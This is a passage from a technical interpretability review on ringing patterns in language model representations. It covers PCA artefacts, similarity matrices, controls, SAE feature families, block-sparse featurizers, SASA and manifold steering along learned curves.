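In all four models, the total turn is much closer to the horseshoe's than to the circle's. The horseshoe also explains the mismatch between Llama's fitted period and its average step. On a horseshoe, 180° of the turn happens in the middle half of the window and only 45° in each outer quarter. The fitted line therefore gives a rotation about 18% faster than the average step does, compared with 20% for Llama.

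Llama's and Qwen's curves both turn somewhat further than this horseshoe can. In a PCA plot, the second component never has more variance than the first, so two pure cosines can turn through at most 270°. Dilation distorts the waves, which might explain the difference. But a curve with no period gives nearly the same figures, so the fit does not establish an intrinsic period. Sinii and Balagansky point out that the fitted period matches the length at which they wrapped the text.

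### What the full similarity matrix adds

The strongest reason to doubt that PCA created the ripples in Haiku too is that the ringing appears in a similarity matrix, which can be computed without PCA. Each cosine similarity uses all the entries of two vectors, so the calculation doesn't discard any dimensions that could have cancelled the oscillation. Ringing in the matrix therefore reflects a pattern in the vectors themselves.

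The random walk's principal components are perfect cosines, yet its full similarity matrix has no positive stripes away from the diagonal. After the mean is subtracted, each row falls with distance and stays negative once it drops below zero. The cosine similarity can rise slightly near the ends of the range. In the row for the first position, for example, it falls to −0.61 and then rises to −0.50. A small rise among negative values is therefore not enough to diagnose ringing.

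The choice of window also doesn't move the stripes in the similarity matrix, as long as the researcher doesn't subtract the mean. The similarity between the vectors for 20 and 60 characters depends only on those two vectors, so it is the same whether the matrix ends at 80 or at 150. The waves in a PCA plot, by contrast, stretch and shrink with the window.

Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the average vectors, the probe weights and the decoder directions, so the ringing in Haiku is unlikely to be an artefact of PCA. Their three-dimensional plots still use PCA, however, and interpreting the number of turns in them calls for the same caution as in the open models. For Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the published evidence consists of such plots and the angles measured in them. A full similarity matrix for the same average vectors would be more informative.

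The matrix cannot identify the cause of the ringing, since stripes can also come from shared digits, as they do for years in Gemma. It also cannot show whether the model uses the pattern. Causal tests can help answer that second question, and they have gone further for numbers than for character counts. For numbers, Zhou and colleagues removed waves of particular frequencies and saw the errors expected from losing them, whereas the tests on Haiku changed the whole character count. A comparable test on a character count would remove only the faster waves and check whether the model starts to misplace line breaks by a few characters.

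### Controls

The most direct control is to repeat the PCA on the same activations, restricted to characters 1 to 80, and see whether the fitted period stays near 155 or falls. For an ideal horseshoe, it would fall to about 90. Wrapping the text at 80 characters is another option, but this also changes the model's input, and the model may represent short lines differently.

Number embeddings have in effect passed this test. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 360 numbers, Zhou and colleagues used 521, and *Convergent Evolution* used 1,000. The periods stayed the same even though the window changed almost threefold. There is no similar evidence for the period of 100 in the helix, because the fit covered only one cycle.

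A second control runs the whole analysis on smoothed noise, made by assigning a random vector to every position and averaging neighbouring vectors until they are about as similar as neighbours in the real data. Repeating this many times gives the range of fitted periods, R² values and total turns that smoothness alone can produce. If the real values fall within that range, they are not evidence of anything beyond smoothness.

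The noise must have the same spread over dimensions as the model's activations. Two unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016, so ringing at −0.2 would be far outside what chance produces. In six dimensions the typical magnitude is about 0.4, and chance alone could produce a trough that deep. Noise confined to a few dimensions may also ring for the reasons given in the capacity argument, which would make it unsuitable as a comparison.

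Shuffling the order of the values is a weaker control than smoothed noise, because it destroys the smoothness together with any period and so cannot separate the two. It can show that a formula does not fit just anything. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed this for their helix by fitting it to numbers in random order and finding that inserting the fitted helix did not help the model.

Researchers should also report results with and without subtracting the mean. Diaconis and colleagues found that subtracting it hardly changed the waves in their voting data, so waves that remain afterwards can still come from smoothness. Subtracting the mean matters much more in a similarity matrix, as the idealised circle showed.

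Finally, held-out data can help, depending on what is held out. New documents will usually give nearly the same averages, so PCA will find the same waves whether the model or the analysis produced them. Leaving out every second character count is no better, since any smooth curve can fill gaps of one character. Leaving out every second number is a much stricter test, because the last-digit waves change sharply from one number to the next and smooth interpolation would miss them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results held when they fitted the helix on some numbers and tested it on others.

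The most informative test for a slow wave is to fit its period on counts from 1 to 100, then predict the angles for counts from 101 to 150 on the same two axes. The prediction should be accurate if the period is fixed, but not if the wave is a horseshoe, whose rotation slows towards the end of the range. The prediction would probably also fail for a rippled curve with dilation, unless one measured position on a logarithmic scale, so a failure would be evidence against a fixed period but not against ripples.

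## Interpreting features that lie on a curve

Researchers can easily misread a curve even after it passes the controls for PCA waves, because they usually examine its features one at a time. Most tools for studying sparse autoencoder (SAE) features treat each decoder direction as a separate concept, which leads to several predictable mistakes when the directions are neighbours on one curve.

### Similarities that do not reflect meaning

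If the decoder directions of two position features have a cosine similarity of −0.25, the negative overlap comes from fitting many values into a few dimensions, not from the features having opposite meanings. On the idealised five-dimensional curve, the vector for 0° is least similar to the vectors for two bearings, 104° and 256°. If both were its opposite, they should be similar to each other, but their cosine similarity is only 0.06. A similarity of −0.25 also places two vectors just 14 degrees past perpendicular.

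Comparing neighbouring rows of the similarity matrix helps distinguish a trough caused by ringing from a real opposition. A ringing trough stays at about the same distance from the diagonal, or moves away gradually if there is dilation, so each value has its trough at a different partner. A real opposition would stay at one particular pair. The test is worth running on uncentred vectors too, because subtracting the mean makes the troughs deeper.

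A line of text has only one length at a time, so features for distant character counts exclude each other in the sense that they are not active together. The angle between two features does not measure this exclusion. Narrow features for 40 and 75 characters exclude each other as strictly as features for 40 and 110, even if the first pair is perpendicular and the second is not.

The opposite mistake is to read a positive similarity far from the diagonal as shared meaning. On the idealised curve, bearings of 0° and 180° have a similarity of 0.20 because the two-cycle waves are back in step there, although the one-cycle waves are opposed. A model that treated two distant values as alike should sometimes confuse them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which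 day comes four days after Monday, and recorded how it divided its probability among the days. Most of the probability went to the right day, and most of the rest to the days next to it.

Distant values sometimes do have something in common, such as the shared digits that produce the bright lines in Gemma's matrix for years. Those lines are exactly 10 or 100 years apart in every row. There is no reason for the spacing of ringing stripes to be a round number, and it changes with the number of dimensions.

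A second peak in a linear probe's response can similarly be mistaken for a second concept. The response follows a row of the similarity matrix, including its humps, so a probe trained to detect 40 characters may respond again near 110. One check is to take the dot product of the probe's weights with the average activation vector for each count. If these products also rise near 110, the geometry of the count explains the second peak. Probes for 41 and 42 should then also respond again, at slightly higher counts. A real second concept would instead make the probe respond to some texts at 110 characters and not to others.

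### Steering with a single decoder direction

To *steer* a model, researchers change its activation vectors while it runs and observe the effect on its output. The usual method is to add a multiple of one direction. On a curve, this also changes the read-outs for other values. In the idealised code, suppose the vector represents 180° and a researcher wants it to represent 0°:

| Read-out for | Original vector (180°) | After adding the direction for 0° | After replacing the vector |
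|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 72° | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 108° | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

Adding the new direction leaves two equal peaks and strengthens the value that the researcher wanted to remove. The result depends on the distance between the values. If the vector starts at 72°, adding the direction for 0° produces a single peak at 36°, halfway between them.

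Steering with individual SAE features often works poorly, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that one reason is that it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. The remedy is to subtract the old value's average vector before adding the new value's, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they changed Haiku's character count. Researchers can test for the problem by reading out every value after an intervention, not just the one they meant to increase.

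### Labels from example texts

Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to. This works badly for a position feature. A feature that peaks 62 characters into a line may be active on "river", "because" and a comma, which have nothing visible in common, and a short excerpt may not show where the line began. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw only vague "newline" features in Haiku. Sinii and Balagansky found that automatic descriptions of position features in open models only partly matched the features' tuning curves.

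A researcher can test whether a feature tracks a quantity or particular words by changing the quantity while keeping the words the same. For example, wrapping the same paragraph at several widths puts each word at several character counts. A position feature will activate at the same counts even when different words fall there, rather than following particular words.

A label should also include which part of the family a feature covers, because individual features are not very stable. Bhalla and colleagues compared features from different SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama. The decoder directions matched poorly, and the activations on random text matched only slightly better. But on points from a single manifold, the SAEs matched closely. Each SAE divided the manifold differently, but its features together preserved much the same shape.

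### Finding the features that belong together

Treating the features as a family requires knowing which ones are in it. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for grouping the features of SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B:

- the cosine similarity of two decoder directions
- conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is
- the correlation between the sizes of their activations
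- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features are active together with what chance would produce
- the couplings in an Ising model

The *Ising model* comes from physics, where it describes magnets. Here, each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a set of states is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active overall. After the model accounts for all the other features, the coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if there is no tendency either way. A third feature that often accompanies both would therefore make them correlated without creating a coupling between them.

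The test used the top three features from each of three families: colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give large values within a family and small ones between families. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the families most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and correlation failed to recover them.

This test is small, with nine features and only nine pairs within families. The way the features were selected may also have biased it against cosine similarity. In their reconstruction experiments, Bhalla and colleagues chose each new feature to explain variance that the previous ones had not, which favours directions unlike those already chosen. If they picked the top three in the same way, the selection partly explains the low similarities within a family.

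Engels and colleagues had earlier used cosine clustering to find weekdays, months and years in GPT-2. The number of features can explain much of the difference. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, the GPT-2 clusters contained 9, 16 and 10 decoder directions. Nine directions spaced evenly around an ideal circle have a similarity of 0.77 to their neighbours, so a threshold of 0.7 links the whole family in a chain. With only three evenly spaced directions, every similarity is −0.5, so no positive threshold links any of them. The earlier success also doesn't show how many families the method misses.

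To find families without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to the on/off states of a whole SAE and grouped features with strong couplings of either sign. They included negative couplings because features that tile a curve are often not active together. They then checked whether each group's activations concentrated in a few principal components. The method recovered families for temperature, colours and political bias, and found an unexpected one related to uncertainty in scientific measurements.

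It is hard to detect that two rare features exclude each other. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in 10,000, they co-occur by chance only about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of exclusion. Exclusion is much easier to detect between position features, because each is active on a sizeable share of all tokens. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround, since features that respond to several things make the co-activation patterns less clear.

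Cosine similarity also misses many connections between layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layers 7 and 8, and on the output of layer 8's multilayer perceptron. They looked for triples in which a feature after layer 7 and a feature of the perceptron's output together predict a feature after layer 8. To test each triple, they removed the perceptron feature's contribution and measured the change in the predicted feature.

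In 38,125 of the 262,735 triples, the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these strong effects, both source features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to the target. However, of the triples whose perceptron feature reached 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. High similarity is therefore a useful lead, but low similarity doesn't rule out a connection.

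The figure for Gemma-3-4B was lower, at 53.6%, and covers only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Droste and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They studied features in general, not families that lie on a curve, so their results provide no direct evidence about how a position feature continues from one layer to the next.

### What the pattern is good for

Once a family is known, a researcher can use the similarity matrix to order its features along the curve without labels, because each feature's most similar companions should be its neighbours. Among ten directions on the idealised curve, neighbours have a similarity of 0.65 and the outer hump reaches only 0.20, so the order is clear. The method fails for five directions on the same curve because they are all perpendicular to one another. It also doesn't show which end comes first, so the researcher still needs a few tuning curves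 to check the result.

Researchers can also use the matrix to estimate how many frequencies the family uses. For the ten idealised directions, it has five eigenvalues of 2 and five of 0. The five nonzero eigenvalues correspond to the constant and two pairs of waves, with one frequency per pair, so the family uses two frequencies. In real data the eigenvalues fall off gradually, so the estimate depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The estimate also does not show whether the waves have fixed periods.

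A quicker way to estimate the number of dimensions is to divide 360° by the angular distance at which similarity first reaches zero. On the idealised curve this is 360/72, or five dimensions. Subtracting the mean makes the estimate wrong, because the first zero moves to 60°, which gives six dimensions when only four remain. A large component shared by all the vectors can remove the zeros.

The pattern is perhaps most useful for comparing layers. If a model refines its estimate without using more dimensions, the central peak narrows and the troughs and humps grow. If it uses more dimensions, the stripes move closer to the diagonal. Gurnee and colleagues saw the first of these patterns in Haiku's early layers. The comparison is fair only if every layer uses the same kind of vector and the same centring. A falling probe error would be independent evidence that the count has become more precise.

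### From a suspected family to a causal test

The following procedure starts with a suspected family of features and ends with an experiment on the model's behaviour. It uses age as an example because Bhalla and colleagues have published a suitable set of prompts, which fill in "They are {age} years old" with 99 different ages. They describe the shape in Llama as a line, so the procedure must allow for the possibility that there is no ringing.

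1. **Measure tuning curves.** Run the prompts and plot every feature's average activation against age. Keep the features that change smoothly, then repeat the measurement with different sentences. A feature that responds to "71" in a price as well is probably tracking the number.
2. **Look for missing members.** Search ordinary text for features that are often active with the ones already found, or that exclude them more than chance predicts. Measure the tuning curves of these candidates too.
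3. **Draw the similarity matrix.** Order the features by where they peak and compute the similarities of their decoder directions, with and without the mean. Ringing requires a row that falls below zero and then rises above it. If age ran along a straight axis, the centred entries would all be near 1 or −1.
4. **Repeat with averages.** The average activation vectors give 99 points on the curve instead of perhaps a dozen. Stripes exactly ten years apart would point to shared digits. If the curve has slow waves, repeat the analysis on half the range and on smoothed noise.
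5. **Rebuild the curve.** Add up only the family's contributions for each prompt, average them by age, and compare the result with the original. A gap at one range of ages suggests that a feature is missing.
6. **Delete the subspace.** Remove the directions along which the averages vary, and in a separate run remove a random subspace of the same size. If the model uses the curve, only the first deletion should harm predictions that depend on age.
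7. **Substitute a different value.** Continue a prompt about a 20-year-old with "They are", and replace the average vector for 20 with the one for 80. The probability of "old" should rise and that of "young" should fall. Compare this with simply adding the decoder direction of a feature that peaks near 80.
8. **Remove only the faster waves.** If the ripples matter, the model should still distinguish young from old but become worse at separating nearby ages.

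If a family passes the first five steps and fails the next two, the curve is present in the activations, but there is no evidence that the model uses it at that layer for that task. Only the last step tests the ripples. It needs a task that depends on exact ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?", because words such as "old" are too coarse.

### Block-sparse featurizers

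The procedure reassembles the pieces of a curve that an SAE has already divided. Newer tools try to learn the curve as one unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a block of several directions as its basic unit. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that also carried out the grouping comparison, so its researchers are testing their own alternative to SAEs.

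A *block-sparse featurizer* writes an activation vector as

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g,

where D_g is a block of b decoder directions and z_g is a list of b coefficients. Most blocks are inactive for any given input, but an active block may use all its coefficients freely. The length of z_g shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which value the concept has.

The method follows from an assumption about how activations arise. If each vector is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces plus noise, and each subspace is usually inactive, then the most probable coefficients minimise

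½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks).

The penalty λ is larger when the data are noisier and when concepts are rarer. An ordinary SAE is the special case with one direction per block, except that it also restricts activations to be positive. Finding the exact minimum is too slow in general, so the researchers tried three approximations. The simplest keeps a fixed number of the longest blocks. The second does the same but uses perpendicular directions within each block. The third shortens every block and drops those that reach zero.

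Coefficients may be negative, so five perpendicular directions are enough for the idealised curve. Ringing among the directions would then disappear, but the curve would still ripple, so researchers would have to look for ringing in the block's average output at each value. The directions inside a block are also arbitrary, because rotating them and adjusting the coefficients to match leaves the output unchanged.

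On artificial data made from known shapes such as circles, spheres and tori, the three versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. An ideal method would have reached 99%. The data satisfied the method's assumption, so the test shows that the method works when that assumption is true, but not that real activations satisfy it.

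The result most relevant to ringing concerns the curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) reports that a single block contains the whole range of orientations. As a curve turns through 360°, one component of the block peaks once, another peaks twice, at 0° and 180°, and others have still higher frequencies. Some neurons that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180° appear to read the two-peak component.

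These are the Fourier modes that make a curve ripple, and they were found in a network without anyone choosing the waves in advance. Gurnee and colleagues credit Gorton with observing ripples in the same network's curve detectors in 2024, although the post calls the modes previously undocumented. The new result adds to that observation by separating the individual frequencies.

In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, the researchers estimated how many dimensions each concept uses. With blocks of 16 directions, most concepts had a *stable rank* of two to four. Stable rank is usually the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so weak ripples barely affect it. The waves that PCA finds in a random walk have a stable rank of only 1.6, even though it takes the first six to account for 91% of the variance. Concepts with a stable rank of two to four could therefore still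 have further, fainter ripples.

Fel, Kowal and Byun also moved through individual blocks in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, and got images of pretzels with different twists or hats with different brims. They do not expect block sparsity to suit every model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the comparison between blocks and SAEs to models that control robots.

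### Feature groups in SASA

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar tool for language models, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), and they too report tests of their own method. SASA keeps a fixed number of groups with the longest coefficient vectors and sets the rest to zero. Its training loss is

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² + λ Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*,

where hᵢ is an activation vector, ĥᵢ is its reconstruction, and E_k and D_k are the encoder and decoder of group k. The last term is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the strengths with which the group acts along its separate dimensions. It pushes unnecessary dimensions towards zero, so a group with room for six dimensions can settle on two.

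Dalili and Mahdavi had proved that the sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE favours splitting a subspace among many directions. For SASA, by contrast, they prove that if a feature's vectors all have the same length and point evenly in all directions of a subspace, the lowest loss puts the whole feature in one group, provided that the group is large enough and the penalty is not too strong. The vectors along a curve don't point in all directions of their subspace, so the proof doesn't rule out several groups each covering an arc.

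On GPT-2, SASA had less *absorption* than five kinds of SAE trained on the same data and schedule. Absorption is an error in which a narrow feature takes over cases that a broader feature should cover. SASA's absorption rate was 0.046, compared with 0.114 for the best SAE. Automatic descriptions predicted SASA's activity about as well (0.833) as the best SAE's (0.840). SASA's reconstructions were slightly worse, explaining 98.9% of the variance, compared with at least 99.3% for every SAE.

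In a separate comparison with SAEs trained by other groups, SASA used half as many tokens. It did slightly worse than the existing SAE on GPT-2 and slightly better than the one on Mistral-7B.

One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. It has six decoder directions, whereas Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years contain 35 in total. These counts are not directly comparable as measures of efficiency. The researchers found that the activations for these concepts need 14 dimensions to reach 90% of their variance, so other groups probably capture some of the variation that the six directions miss. The group also combines several curves, and separating weekdays from months requires further analysis.

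Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that SASA finds a subspace but not how values are arranged in it. A researcher would still have to label the values, order them and check for ripples.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, use a method they call manifold steering, which starts from labelled examples instead of a learned dictionary. For each possible answer to a set of questions, they averaged the activation vectors at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the averages to 64 dimensions with PCA and joined them with a cubic spline, a standard way to draw a smooth curve through points. To steer from Monday to Thursday, they replaced the model's activation with successive points on this curve, passing through Tuesday and Wednesday.

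The comparison method, *linear steering*, follows the straight line between the same two end points. Its output often jumped from one day to another without passing through the days between. The researchers call this "teleportation", and the idealised curve shows how ringing can cause it. Halfway along the straight line from 0° to 180°, the read-outs are 0.60 for both end points, while 90°, the value that should come halfway, has the lowest read-out of all, −0.20.

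To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers also fitted a curve to the model's unaltered output probabilities. At each of 50 steps they computed the distance from the steered output p to the nearest point q on that curve, using

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The total along a path is its departure from normal behaviour.

They then reversed the experiment, starting from a path along the output curve and searching for activation vectors that would produce those outputs. These vectors lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. The last two columns of the table give this fit as an R², where 1 is a perfect match with the activation curve.

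| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path | Fit of activations found from outputs | Fit of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Part of the advantage in the first two columns comes from the method itself. The curve passes through the average vector for Tuesday, and inserting that vector should make the model answer "Tuesday". The reverse experiment is better evidence for a link between the two curves because its search targeted only the outputs, but the match for ages is weak.

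Distances between the activations for different ages give further support. Distance along the activation curve has a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the output curve, while straight-line distance has a correlation of only 0.36. A rippled curve would produce this kind of gap, because ringing brings distant values closer together. On the idealised curve, the vectors for 0° and 180° are 1.26 apart, less than the 1.41 between 0° and 72°. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test whether ringing is the cause.

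The method also worked on surfaces. In one task, the model read random walks over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words and learned the layout from the text alone. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row with little effect on the column. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along curved paths moved the car smoothly uphill, but steering along straight paths blurred the car and then made it jump.

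All these tasks have a known order and an answer that directly names the value. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have not tested more abstract concepts, longer outputs or intermediate steps of a calculation. Fitting the curve also requires labels, so the method can move a model along a family that researchers already understand but cannot discover a new one. None of the main experiments with block-sparse featurizers, SASA or manifold steering used a character count, the quantity for which the evidence of ringing is clearest.
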